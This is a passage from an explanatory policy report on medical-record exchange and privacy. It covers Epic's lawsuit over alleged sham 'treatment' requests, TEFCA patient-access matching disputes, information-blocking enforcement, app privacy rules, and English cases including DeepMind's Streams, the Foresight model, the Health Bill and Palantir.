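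Cases are harder than GuardDog's when a single organization may collect records for care and then have other uses for them. Keeler gives clinical trials and companies that are both insurers and providers as examples. An AI company could be in the same position if it employed a few licensed doctors, treated some patients and also ran a data business. Epic's suit probably won't settle what such a company may do, because Epic alleges that the defendants provided no treatment at all. Keeler warned in January that a broad ruling on what "treatment" means, or one that made companies strictly liable for later misuse, could still make combining telehealth with record retrieval legally riskier.

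AI also makes misuse more profitable. A language model could cheaply search 17,000 charts for people who took a particular drug, a job that would otherwise take a large staff. Health Gorilla advertises the data it delivers as "AI-ready", which would be as useful to a fraudulent buyer as it is to a hospital. A model could also write plausible visit notes for patients nobody had seen, which would be harder to spot than the junk documents described in the complaint.

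### Oversight since June 2026

The Code of Federal Regulations already lets HHS's health technology office suspend a QHIN that it finds responsible for a "Threat Condition", or order the QHIN to suspend one of its participants. Suspending a participant is probably more practical, because suspending a whole network would also cut off its honest clinics. *Consequences for QHIN Non-Compliance* (2026), a procedure from the Sequoia Project, which coordinates TEFCA for the government, took effect on June 4.

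On June 26 the health technology office announced a new contract to check that organizations in TEFCA follow its rules, and more reviews of QHINs and their participants. It also said it would refer possible fraud to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, the department's inspector general or the Justice Department, according to HHS's *ONC Strengthens TEFCA*. The referrals could matter most, because investigators can demand bank records and contracts that a network company has no power to obtain. The announcement did not mention Health Gorilla. In August, CMS's *Health Gorilla* page still carried the company's description of how it verifies and retrieves records for patients' apps.

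The private networks are tightening their rules too. Carequality (2026) proposed a list of implementers and connections suspended, terminated or made inactive for breaking its rules, and opened a 30-day objection period in April. Members had asked for this information. The list would make it harder for a company expelled by one implementer to join through another, but it would not catch an owner who returned under a new company name unless Carequality also listed the people involved. eHealth Exchange (2026), another national network, reported that it had made its application process stricter and managed 11 corrective action plans.

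These measures have to keep up with fast growth. According to HHS, TEFCA's total rose from 464 million at the end of 2025 to more than 1 billion by late June 2026. Carequality handles about that much in a month, so reviews limited to TEFCA would miss most of the traffic, including the Carequality exchanges through which GuardDog got its records.

HHS has not explained how its reviewers will check that a request was really for treatment. Reading a company's paperwork would not be enough, since GuardDog had a case study describing its clinical care. Reviewers could instead ask a few dozen patients from a company's requests whether they had ever heard of the company.

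## Individual access through TEFCA: letting a patient's app request records from every provider

TEFCA's individual access services let a patient verify her identity with an app and use it to request her records from providers across the network. The companies in Epic's lawsuit, by contrast, allegedly got charts by claiming to treat people who had never heard of them. According to the Sequoia Project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, treatment and individual access are currently the only purposes for which TEFCA members must answer a request, and they may not charge for either.

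Individual access through TEFCA is meant to let patients verify their identity once and make one request, instead of logging in to every provider's portal. The Sequoia Project's *TEFCA for Individuals* describes patients getting their data in one place, through an app of their choice. This would most help people who have moved often or see several doctors, and it could find records at a hospital the patient had forgotten. However, hospitals that use Epic still ask patients to log in, and in 2026 hospitals and network companies disagreed about whether providers should have to release records without a login.

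### From an identity check to a record

Suppose the patient with the A1c of 8.1 percent has lived in three states and wants her whole history in one app. The app first sends her to a credential service provider, a company that checks identities. The check must meet a federal standard called Identity Assurance Level 2, and often involves photographing a driver's license and taking a selfie. The company then gives the app a signed digital token listing the verified details.

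The app next sends a query through its QHIN. Version 3.0 of the Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation SOP* (2026), the procedure for individual access, requires the query to include the token, her name, birth date and full address, and an email address or mobile number. GuardDog needed no such proof that a patient was involved when it requested charts for "treatment", so its method would be much harder to use here. But the Sequoia Project only encourages hospitals to check that the token is genuine, so a hospital that skips the check could accept a forged one.

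The network then has to find her records. Epic runs its own QHIN, which searches its members and sends back a list of those likely to have treated her. A portal can't do this search, so she has to know which hospital to log in to.

Each hospital on the list can answer with a link to its portal's login page. It can send the link after matching as little as her name and birth date, because her password protects the chart. A hospital can instead release her records without a login if her details match only one of its patients. The app must then compare the details on the hospital's chart with its own before it requests any documents, a step the Sequoia Project calls the "demographics double-check". If the details don't agree, the app must reject the match and tell the hospital, but it can still offer her the login page.

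A hospital has to support only one of these answers. Epic tells app developers that patients will log in to each hospital through MyChart, its patient portal, so that the app gets the right person's records. A patient of three Epic hospitals would therefore prove her identity once and then log in three times. Epic plans to let patients share records from all their linked organizations at once, starting in late 2026. This would help only patients with a MyChart login, and only with records from hospitals that use Epic.

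### Wrong matches and refusals

If a hospital matches a patient to the wrong chart, her app receives a stranger's record. This exposes the stranger's diagnoses, and the hospital may have to report a breach. It could also harm the patient, since an AI assistant that reads the record might warn her about a drug allergy she doesn't have or fail to mention one she does have.

If a hospital refuses the request or fails to find the patient, she gets no records from it. She may not notice, because the app can still build a summary that looks complete from what the other hospitals sent.

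Even very rare wrong matches can add up, because every request searches many hospitals. In a hypothetical example, one million patients each send a request that reaches 200 hospitals, for a total of 200 million searches. Each patient has charts at four of the hospitals, so there are 4 million charts to find.

| | Looser matching rule | Stricter matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches | 1 in 100,000 searches | 1 in 1,000,000 searches |
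| Strangers' records sent | About 2,000 | About 200 |
| Share of patients' own charts missed | 5 percent | 15 percent |
| Patients' own charts missed | 200,000 | 600,000 |

Although the looser rule is right 99.999 percent of the time, it still sends out about 2,000 strangers' records. The stricter rule prevents about 1,800 of those errors but leaves 400,000 more charts missing.

A double-check by the app that caught nine in ten wrong matches would reduce them from 2,000 to about 200 without such a large drawback. It would probably do worse in the hardest cases, though, because the app compares much the same details as the hospital did. Twins with similar first names, for example, may share a birth date, surname and address. The app also can't detect another patient's results that a clerk misfiled in the right patient's chart. And by the time the app rejects a match, the hospital has already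 sent it some of the stranger's personal details.

Requiring a login prevents most wrong matches, because a patient's password opens only that patient's account. But it shuts out patients who have lost their passwords or never had a portal account, and they may be the people who most need help collecting their records.

### The 2026 dispute over automatic answers

In February, the Sequoia Project's *TEFCA Individual Access Services (IAS) Exchange Purpose Changes Under Consideration* (2026) called responses to these requests "suboptimal" and attributed this to technical differences and unclear policy. The project, working with the federal health technology office, proposed the double-check and a rule that would require a hospital to respond when at least seven verified details matched. Patients could also supply a nickname, maiden name or old address to help find older charts.

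The March draft of the Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation SOP* (2026) included a standard consent, under which the patient would let the app request all her records from every organization in TEFCA's directory until she revoked her consent. A hospital could ask the app for proof of this consent, but would have to respond if it received the proof and the details matched. The seven details would now have to include her first name, last name and birth date. From August 1, 2027, hospitals that offered a login page would also have to respond on the basis of a match.

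The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, asked for a delay. In a letter of April 24, *AHA Comments on TEFCA Individual Access Procedure* (2026), it objected that nobody had built or tested the consent process or validated the matching rules. HIPAA requires hospitals to verify the identity and authority of anyone requesting a record, and the association argued that hospitals could not do this if they had to rely on the app's assurances. It added that the draft ignored state consent laws and that hospitals might leave TEFCA if they had to accept these risks.

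The association wanted Congress to create a safe harbor for hospitals that follow the procedure, so that a hospital would not be liable or have to notify anyone of a breach if an app lied about a patient's consent. Alternatively, HHS could issue regulations stating that these hospitals have met their duty to verify. The association also wanted apps to follow the same privacy and security rules as hospitals, because hospitals currently bear the legal risk for an app's mistakes.

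Supporters of automatic answers argue that patients already have a right to their records and that TEFCA should make that right usable. The April slides in the Sequoia Project's *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026) describe the purpose as letting people "use network scale" to find and get copies of their health information. Hospitals were already supposed to respond, and the new rules would define when a match was good enough. CommonWell Health Alliance (2026), a network organization, backed the draft on the same day the hospitals objected. It suggested stronger matching and simpler requirements, and warned that "we no longer have the luxury of continuing to delay".

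Supporters can also point out that hospitals already answer treatment requests automatically when the patient's details match, without any proof that the patient is involved. It is odd that a patient who has shown her license may face more obstacles than a company that gives "treatment" as the purpose of its request. Hospitals can reply that a treatment request should come from a provider bound by HIPAA, while a consumer app usually is not. That is a good argument for regulating the apps but a weaker one for making the patient log in again, because a login doesn't control what the app does with her records afterward.

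The hospitals' complaint about liability is more convincing. A hospital that follows the procedure shouldn't be liable for false information from an app. But a broad safe harbor would give hospitals less reason to match patients to their records carefully, and if hospitals no longer had to report breaches caused by apps, someone else would have to tell the patient.

The final procedure took effect on August 3, 2026, and gave hospitals most of what they had asked for on verification. The Sequoia Project dropped the standard consent, the seven-detail rule and the 2027 deadline. Hospitals can set their own matching policies and continue to require a login. The American Hospital Association credited the changes to its own recommendations and those of others in *Updated TEFCA Recognized Coordinating Entity procedures retains provider verification*. The Sequoia Project also removed Social Security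 numbers from the details that identity checkers must be able to verify, which reduces the data thieves could steal but removes a good way to tell similar patients apart.

Hospitals did not get a safe harbor, which the Sequoia Project has no power to grant. The double-check helps them somewhat, because HIPAA does not require a breach notice if a hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. But apps don't have to perform the check until January 1, 2027, while hospitals have been able to release records without a login under the new procedure since August. The Sequoia Project still intends to require answers without a login "as soon as practicable", so the dispute will probably return.

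### The ban on information blocking

Hospitals and software companies that hold records back may also be breaking federal law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned information blocking. *Enforcement Alert*, from the federal health technology office (ONC), defines this as a practice likely to interfere with, prevent or materially discourage the use or exchange of electronic health information. ONC's regulations contain exceptions, including some for protecting privacy and security.

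Information blocking is harder to prove against a hospital than against a company. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, explains that a developer of certified software or an exchange network is liable if it knew or should have known that its practice was likely to interfere with access to records. A provider is liable only if it knew that the practice was both unreasonable and likely to interfere. A hospital that insists on a portal login probably isn't blocking information, since TEFCA's procedure permits it. A hospital that ignored patients' requests for months would find it harder to defend itself.

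Developers and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the HHS inspector general's page *Information Blocking*. Providers can lose some Medicare payments. The health technology office can also withdraw a developer's certification, which could be worse than a fine because hospitals need certified software to avoid certain Medicare payment cuts.

Mondaq's *The wait is over*, a law firm's article, counted nearly 1,600 information-blocking complaints by February 2026 and no enforcement since 2021. That month the office began sending notices of nonconformity to software developers accused of information blocking. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, called this the first potential enforcement action in the nearly ten years since the ban. A notice starts an inquiry and does not establish that the developer broke the law.

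In July, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reported the office's finding that fewer companies may be obstructing data, although some could be doing so often. This may mean the ban had some effect even without penalties, but the exchanges' reports don't measure how often hospitals turn away individual patients.

The office has been slower to change the rules themselves. Its October rule removed 14 of the 60 requirements for certified software but put off decisions on information blocking, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The December 2025 proposal would have made explicit that the ban on information blocking protects access by automated means, including AI systems. Developers of AI assistants will have to wait for that assurance, and hospitals can keep relying on the existing exceptions.

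### The Health Tech Ecosystem

CMS, the Medicare agency, is promoting the apps that would make these requests. In July 2025 it launched the Health Tech Ecosystem, a voluntary initiative in which companies pledge to share data and build tools for patients, including AI assistants that answer questions using a person's own records. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* reports that 60 companies joined, including Epic, Google and UnitedHealth. It calls the goal worthy but the plan light on details, and cites experts' concerns about data security and providers with few resources.

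In June 2026 CMS created an Office of Health Technology and Products, partly to support the initiative. Amy Gleason leads both. Officials describe the initiative and TEFCA as complementary, and the two already overlap on matching. In its procedure, the Sequoia Project encourages hospitals to consider the matching methods that emerge from the CMS effort. A method that CMS's partners develop voluntarily could therefore become the one hospitals use to decide whether to release a chart without a login.

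More apps would give patients more choice, and competition might improve them. But HIPAA would not cover most of them, and a company's pledge to CMS is not a federal privacy law. An app that uses TEFCA must at least accept privacy rules by contract.

### What an access app must promise

Those rules are in the Sequoia Project's *Individual Access Service (IAS) Provider Requirements* (2026), whose current version took effect on March 17. Before a patient first uses the service, the app must give her a plain-language privacy notice and get her express consent to it. The notice must state who may receive her information, how long the app will keep it, whether the app may sell it and whether HIPAA applies. The Senate committee dropped a similar warning about HIPAA from S. 3097.

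An app must ask for a patient's consent again before using her information in a materially different way. OpenAI replaced its promise about training on health conversations without committing to ask existing users. An app bound by these rules could not apply such a change to information it already held without asking. If a patient complains that an app should have told her about a change, the app must prove that the change was immaterial. The rules do not forbid training AI on her records, but the app would have to describe that purpose in enough detail for her to understand it.

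The app needs a separate, clearly labeled consent to sell a patient's information or use it for targeted advertising. She can revoke consent electronically, but she then loses the service and cannot undo what the app has already done. She can export her data, and she can have them deleted unless the law forbids it or they are in audit logs. The app must encrypt her information and tell her about a breach.

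The app must also promise to notify her within three business days of receiving a subpoena, warrant or similar demand, unless the law prohibits this, so she can object. The same deadline applies after it gives or sells her information to the police. If she has consented to sale, an app could therefore sell her records to a police department and tell her afterward. S. 3097 would forbid such a sale without legal process.

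These are stronger promises than most consumer health apps have to make, but they bind only the app that requests the records. The Sequoia Project lists 29 such apps, including HealthEx, which supplies records to Claude, and b.well, which supplied them to ChatGPT. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. If a patient has HealthEx fetch her chart through TEFCA and then connects HealthEx to Claude, HealthEx must keep these promises about its copy, but Anthropic's terms govern what Claude reads. HealthEx must warn her in its notice that others may use her data in ways HealthEx can't control.

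QHINs are the first to enforce the rules on their apps, but they earn money from the companies they are supposed to supervise, as in the Health Gorilla case. The list also includes Unit 387, which Epic sued along with Health Gorilla. Being listed is not evidence of misuse, and a company may properly collect records this way for a patient's injury claim if the patient agrees.

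## England: DeepMind at the Royal Free, the Foresight model and the Single Patient Record

In England, a single decision can put millions of medical records into a shared system, because the National Health Service (NHS) treats nearly everyone. Arguments about privacy often concern who had the authority to decide. In 2015 a London hospital trust sent the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Researchers later trained a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people, inside a system controlled by NHS England, the service's national body. Parliament is now considering a bill that would let the health secretary require hospitals and doctors across the country to share records.

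### Confidentiality and the right to opt out

English doctors owe their patients a duty of confidence, which judges have developed case by case. Someone who receives information in confidence may not pass it on, or use it for another purpose, without justification. The duty applies alongside the GDPR, so a hospital can have a legal basis under the GDPR and still breach a patient's confidence.

Consent is the usual justification for disclosing confidential patient information. The law can also require disclosure, as when a doctor reports a case of measles, and a strong public interest can justify it, as when a patient threatens to hurt somebody. For research and some other medical purposes, section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 lets the government set aside the duty of confidentiality when asking every patient for consent would be impractical. Researchers apply under the Control of Patient Information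 Regulations (COPI), and an independent group advises on their applications.

Doctors can usually treat consent as implied when they share information for a patient's own care. Suppose the patient with the A1c of 8.1 percent lives in Leeds. Her general practitioner (GP) can refer her to a diabetes clinic and send the result along without asking her to sign anything. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, accepts implied consent if the staff need the information for her direct care, she would reasonably expect them to have it, she could find out how they use it, and she has not objected. An English hospital therefore has to consider whether the use would surprise the patient, while HIPAA's permission for treatment depends only on the purpose.

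Since 2018, people in England have also had a national data opt-out, which tells the NHS not to use their confidential information for research and planning. A separate "Type 1" opt-out, which patients register with their GP, keeps identifiable records from leaving the practice for anything except care. Both originated in care.data, a plan to collect GP records in a national database. The NHS sent households a leaflet in January 2014, but many people said they never saw it. The government paused the plan within weeks and closed it in 2016. More than a million people opted out in a month in response to a similar plan in 2021, which the government postponed indefinitely.

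The opt-out applies to fewer uses than its name suggests:

| Use of the patient's record | What justifies it | Does the national opt-out apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic reads her GP's results | Implied consent | No |
| She signs up for a study | Her explicit consent | No |
| A doctor reports an infectious disease | Legal duty | No |
| Researchers get her identifiable record without asking her | Section 251 support | Usually |
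| Researchers read her record with identifiers removed, on an NHS system | The NHS does not treat it as confidential patient information | Generally no |

The last row covers much modern research. If a patient's record is pseudonymised, the GDPR still applies to it, but her opt-out generally does not.

### Streams at the Royal Free

The Royal Free trust, which runs hospitals in north London, wanted to detect acute kidney injury sooner. This sudden loss of kidney function can kill a patient within days. In September 2015 the trust signed an agreement with DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, to develop a phone app called Streams.

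The app relied on a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. Software compared each new result with the patient's earlier ones and, if the level had risen sharply, sent an alert with the relevant history to a specialist's phone. It used a formula the NHS already recommended and no machine learning. To build and test the app, the trust gave DeepMind about five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million people, followed by regular updates, without telling the patients.

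In March 2017, Julia Powles, a law researcher, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had revealed the scale of the deal, published a critique in the journal *Health and Technology*. The trust and DeepMind had described the whole transfer as direct care, for which consent is implied. Powles and Hodson objected that most of the 1.6 million patients would never have a kidney injury, and that many had finished their treatment before the app existed. The records included details such as HIV status and abortions. Powles and Hodson also doubted that DeepMind was only a processor acting on the trust's instructions, because a short agreement had left so much to the company.

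DeepMind and the trust responded that the paper contained serious errors and treated an ordinary arrangement as unprecedented. They said every hospital uses outside software to handle identifiable records, including those of past patients. An alert system does need patients' histories, because one creatinine result means little without the patient's normal level, and a hospital can't know in advance who will arrive as an emergency.

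That is a good reason to hold old creatinine results but a much weaker one to hold a record of an abortion. The reason also applies only once doctors are using the app. DeepMind began receiving records in November 2015, but doctors did not start using Streams in earnest until early 2017, so for more than a year the records helped a company develop a product. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, told the trust that testing an app was not direct care and that implied consent therefore did not cover it.

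The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, reached a similar conclusion in July 2017, finding that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The ICO found that patients would not reasonably have expected this use, that the trust had not told them enough about it, and that the trust had not shown that testing required 1.6 million records. It imposed no fine but made the trust promise to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful.

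The ICO acted against the trust because the trust was the data controller. DeepMind faced no penalty, but according to a July 2017 news article reposted by techyes, it welcomed the ICO's decision and admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". According to the same article, the contract had always ruled out sharing the data with Google or analyzing it with AI.

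Streams seems to have helped with diagnosis. In an evaluation published in 2019, the share of kidney injury cases that emergency staff at the Royal Free missed fell from 12.4 to 3.3 percent after the app arrived, though the researchers did not find a clear improvement in patients' recovery. By then DeepMind had announced that the Streams team would move to Google itself. DeepMind had publicly promised in 2016 that it would never link the records to Google accounts or products. The move did not break that promise, but patients now had to rely on Google to keep it. Google retired the app in 2021.

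### Why *Prismall v Google* failed

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He claimed misuse of private information, a civil wrong that grew out of breach of confidence, and alleged that the companies had obtained the records partly for their own commercial benefit.

In England, one person can sue on behalf of a group without asking its members, but only if they all have the same interest in the claim. The UK Supreme Court made this difficult for privacy cases in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), because damages normally depend on what happened to each individual. Prismall tried to avoid the problem by relying only on facts true of everyone in the group, so the judges had to decide whether the least affected patient would have a realistic claim.

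One hypothetical patient has a record that mentions an abortion she has told nobody about. Another went to the emergency department once with a broken wrist and posted a photograph of it from the waiting room. A claim that ignores the woman's individual circumstances must be judged as if her case were no stronger than the man's.

The High Court struck out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The appeal judges reasoned that some patients had made their own treatment public, so the members of the group did not all have the same expectation of privacy. If Prismall had relied on the details that made individual claims strong, the members would no longer have had the same interest. The judges said that group claims of this kind would always be very difficult to bring.

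Patients can still sue individually, but the damages would usually be smaller than the legal costs. No court decided whether DeepMind was entitled to the records, and American judges left the equivalent question open in *Dinerstein v. Google*. A regulator did at least make a finding in the English case, but patients received no money from it.

### Foresight and the Covid records

Foresight is a generative model that predicts medical events. Its developers, mostly at University College London and King's College London, started with Llama 2, a model Meta had released publicly. They turned each person's coded history into a sequence of items, such as diagnoses, hospital admissions and vaccinations, and trained the model to predict the next item, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word. For the patient in Leeds, the sequence might run from a diabetes diagnosis to a first prescription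 and an eye check, and the model would estimate what is likely to follow.

According to *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the project, Foresight's training data came from eight datasets and contained about 8 billion events from 57 million people, or roughly 140 per person. One dataset held records that the NHS had collected from GPs early in the pandemic under a legal direction limited to Covid-19 planning and research.

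The researchers announced Foresight in May 2025. The NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research center, reported that an earlier version had shown promise in forecasting patients' future disorders, symptoms and medications at two hospital trusts. Most GPs first heard about the new, far larger version from the publicity.

A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected. GPs are the data controllers of their patients' records and had agreed to help with a pandemic. The committee said nobody had consulted it about training an AI model, and asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the ICO. In June, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that NHS England had paused the project and that experts had warned that people could still be identifiable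 from records without names.

The project's defense rested mainly on its safeguards. The NHS had removed direct identifiers, and the researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, a computer system where approved people can analyze records but can't take them away. The model and its predictions stayed there too, which matters because a model can memorize some of its training records. Meta received no patient data. Other industry partners supplied computing power but, according to the slides, could not see the data or the model or influence the research.

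These precautions address the risk of an outsider reading someone's record, but the GPs objected to how authorized researchers used records they could already see. Unlike a hospital that signs its own contract with an AI company, the GPs had no say when someone proposed a new purpose for the data.

The researchers maintained that Foresight was Covid research. The claim has some merit, because Covid raises the risk of heart attacks and the pandemic delayed other care, so a study limited to respiratory illness would miss much of the harm. But a model trained on people's whole medical histories is general by design. The May 2025 announcement promised predictions of hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses, and barely mentioned Covid. If Covid research includes every illness the virus might indirectly affect, the restriction to Covid research rules out very little.

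### What happened after the pause

Most of the public account of what followed comes from medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group that had complained to the ICO about the project. In that complaint, medConfidential (2025) wrote that it had no confidence in the assurances of NHS England's privacy leadership. Its later post, *The Adolescent Health Study*, is openly hostile and accuses the researchers of cheating, but it quotes at length from their August 2026 preprint.

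According to medConfidential, the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), whose data science center arranged access to the records, told the ICO that NHS England made all decisions about access. The ICO therefore concluded that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not. The ICO's report does not appear to be public.

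medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts HDR UK. It credits a senior HDR UK scientist with coordinating approvals for the data, and it tells other researchers to contact the center if they want access. This is suggestive but not conclusive. A research center can organize applications and answer emails while another body makes the final decision. The stronger evidence against the arrangement is that nobody sought advice on Foresight from NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, which reviews requests to use records. After the pause, eight other projects that used the Covid data did go to the group, according to medConfidential, and most had to improve their applications before it was satisfied.

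According to the preprint, the team had trained several versions of the model, one of them on the full dataset, and had tested predictions of direct and indirect Covid outcomes. It had not yet asked NHS England to check any results for release when access stopped. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential asks what the claims of success in 2025 were based on if no checked results had left the system. The question is fair, because the announcement described the model's potential to save lives when nobody outside the project could examine how well it worked.

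medConfidential's proposed alternative is to test models inside the secure environment and release only the knowledge gained from them. It gives the example of the RECOVERY trial, which found that the steroid dexamethasone helped certain Covid patients. Other scientists could check that finding, and doctors could act on it. A model file of several gigabytes, which may contain traces of patients' records, is much harder to check. The approach has a cost, however. If a model's main benefit is to forecast what will happen to an individual patient, a hospital cannot get that benefit from a published summary.

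Foresight was still paused in the latest accounts from medConfidential, which says the researchers never submitted it for the approval that other projects had to seek. In 2026 the government loosened the limit that caused the dispute, issuing a new direction that permits wider reuse of the GP records collected for Covid. A future version of Foresight might therefore have a clearer legal basis, but patients and GPs who accepted the collection in 2020 were told it was for Covid.

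### What the Health Bill would change

A hospital in England may be unable to open notes from a GP practice across the road, though many people assume that any NHS doctor can already see their whole history. Some regions have connected their systems through shared care records, but these are not linked nationally. The Health Bill, which the government introduced in May 2026, would provide the legal basis for a Single Patient Record that clinicians and patients could see anywhere in England.

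The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), says the health secretary would make regulations on who may supply data, who must supply it, who may see it and how the system is enforced. The single patient record would draw on existing systems wherever possible instead of replacing them. By March 2027, clinicians should have better access to records for at least 80 percent of patients. From 2028, all patients should be able to see a core set of their own data in the NHS App, with the full range available by 2030. The rollout would start with maternity care and frailty in old age.

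Safety is the best argument for the Single Patient Record. The fact sheet cites a 2025 report on 611 women who died during pregnancy or in the following year. Fragmented care and poor communication between providers were a significant factor in nearly half of the deaths. A shared record could not have prevented all of these, since staff who share a record can still fail to talk to each other, but a midwife without access to a record of a woman's heart condition is at a disadvantage.

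The claimed savings are small relative to the size of the NHS. *DHSC set to become data controller for GP data*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, reports that the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) expects the Single Patient Record to save doctors 500,000 hours a year. The NHS in England has somewhat under 200,000 doctors, so each would save about three hours a year. The department also expects to save more than £20 million a year on medicines, roughly a thousandth of what the NHS spends on them. It describes these figures as early, high-level estimates.

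The public seems to support the Single Patient Record. In government-sponsored discussions in 2024 and 2025, most of about 2,000 participants were in favor, though they wanted strong security and openness about how the record would be used. Support for letting hospitals see information such as allergies doesn't settle who should control the system that provides it.

### Who would control the record

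The partners who own a GP practice currently decide how to share its records and are accountable for any mistakes (Ali, 2026). Writing from the point of view of a doctor training in general practice, Ali worries in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that control over records would pass from clinicians to politicians.

Pulse understands that GPs would stay in charge of the data they hold locally, while DHSC would probably become a controller of the data once it reached the Single Patient Record. The department told the magazine that practices would not be liable if someone later passed data from the record to a third party, such as a researcher. This should reassure GPs who worry about being sued, but they would also lose responsibility for what happens to the data next, and with it much of their ability to object.

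The BMA is mainly concerned about this loss of oversight. In its *GPs have 'real concerns' over Single Patient Record* (2026), David Wrigley, deputy chair of its GP committee, said GPs needed clarity that the government would not take away their role in protecting records. The BMA also asked whether the system would link existing records or copy them all into a store under government control. This matters because a practice would still hold the data if the system fetched a result from it when a clinic asked. If the records were copied, the department would keep its copy whatever the practice did.

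GPs would have little power to refuse, because the bill would allow offences or civil penalties to enforce sharing. Supporters can argue that a record is not much use if any practice can leave its patients out, and that one cautious GP should not be able to keep an allergy from an emergency doctor. These arguments are persuasive for direct care.

### Use beyond direct care

The government says the bill creates no new legal route for research or planning. Under a clause that preserves existing law, an organization could obtain data from the Single Patient Record for these purposes only if it had another legal basis, such as support under COPI.

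medConfidential's *Wes Streeting's final Bill*, named after the health secretary who introduced the legislation, reads it very differently. It objects that the bill contains no opt-out from the record and would let the health secretary set aside duties of confidence. He could also obtain and disclose data under tests as loose as what he considers "expedient". The group adds that patients would see who had opened their records only to the extent he allowed, and that staff anywhere in the British Islands could have access.

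medConfidential overstates some of this. It first described one clause as requiring the NHS to do whatever politicians decided with medical records, then added a note that the clause mostly continued existing limits on publication. It also treats powers a minister could use as if he had already decided to use them. But broad powers matter in a bill that would last for decades, because a later minister with different intentions would inherit them.

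*The Single Patient Record*, a briefing for members of Parliament from Understanding Patient Data and two charity groups, criticises the bill in more measured terms. Understanding Patient Data describes itself as independent, though DHSC and NHS England are among its funders. The briefing supports a shared record, and research that benefits the public. It mainly argues that sharing for care and for approved research is already lawful, so the bill would mostly change how routinely it happens and who is in charge.

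The dispute about research is probably best understood as one about ease of access. Suppose a university has permission to study the records of everyone with diabetes. Today the data are spread across thousands of GP practices, so the university must either persuade many of them to cooperate or rely on a national collection, which needs its own legal direction. If the Single Patient Record already held the data, a similar permission could give the university access to all of them at once. The law on research would be unchanged, but researchers could use it far more easily. That would be good for medicine, but it would also remove delays that have given doctors and campaigners time to object.

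The rules that the preserving clause relies on may also change. According to the briefing, the government is reviewing the national data opt-out and may reform COPI to give researchers faster access. Parliament is therefore being asked to accept a safeguard that ministers might later weaken. The briefing recommends separate protections for direct care and for uses such as planning and AI development, and a legal ban on using identifiable data for marketing or insurance without consent.

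Ministers have not decided whether patients will be able to keep their entire records out of the system. The national opt-out does not apply to direct care, so the patient in Leeds could use it and still have her GP's notes appear in the Single Patient Record. A general right to refuse would leave some doctors without information they need, but she might accept that risk to keep one consultation private. Letting patients hide particular entries would be a reasonable compromise, and emergency doctors could be allowed to open them if they record a reason.

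Giving patients access to their own records also carries risks. In 2022, after doctors raised concerns about safety and workload, the NHS paused a plan to show patients new GP entries automatically. An abusive partner who checks a woman's phone could read what she told her doctor about him. Most families will be like the one in the government's fact sheet, where an elderly man wants his son to see his records, but GPs will still need a quick way to hide an entry from the app.

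### The Palantir platform

Much of the mistrust concerns Palantir, an American data company that also works for armed forces and immigration authorities. It leads the group that supplies the NHS Federated Data Platform, software that connects data an organization holds in separate systems. A hospital might use it to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. The contract is worth up to £330 million.

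*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that each participating trust has its own version of the platform and remains the controller of its data. NHS England runs a national version, and local bodies remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data with it. *Palantir's NHS platform expands into GP patient data sharing* (Nicholson, 2026) reported in September that the platform was also receiving data from five GP practices.

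medConfidential calls the planned record the "Single Palantir Record". The government says that it has not chosen any suppliers and that no single company will dominate. Still, the connection isn't imaginary. The bill would abolish NHS England and move its work, including its data infrastructure, into DHSC. The department would then be responsible for both the Palantir platform and the new record, and it could decide to link them.

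James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was leading people to use the national opt-out, with about 60,000 more doing so in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). The opt-out is poorly suited to this protest because it does not stop a hospital from using Palantir's software for a patient's care, but does withdraw the patient's identifiable record from cancer studies unrelated to the company.

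*Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the end of September that another 44,000 people had filed objections under the GDPR. This right fits their complaint better because it can apply to a hospital's use of data for care as well as for research. An NHS body that receives an objection must stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, and it will probably argue that running a hospital is such a ground. NHS England has said it will respond.

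Two parliamentary committees recommended that the government end Palantir's contract at the first opportunity, in March 2027. On November 16, Frith instead told MPs that the government would extend it to March 2029 while it held a new competition, according to *Palantir and the NHS*, a page by the campaign group EveryDoctor. The government cited continuity of care. *Palantir* (2026), a statement from the Doctors' Association UK, called the decision a missed opportunity and asked for an exit plan now, before the NHS has chosen a replacement. On the current timetable, Palantir will still be supplying the NHS when patients first see the Single Patient Record in 2028.

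### Where the bill stands

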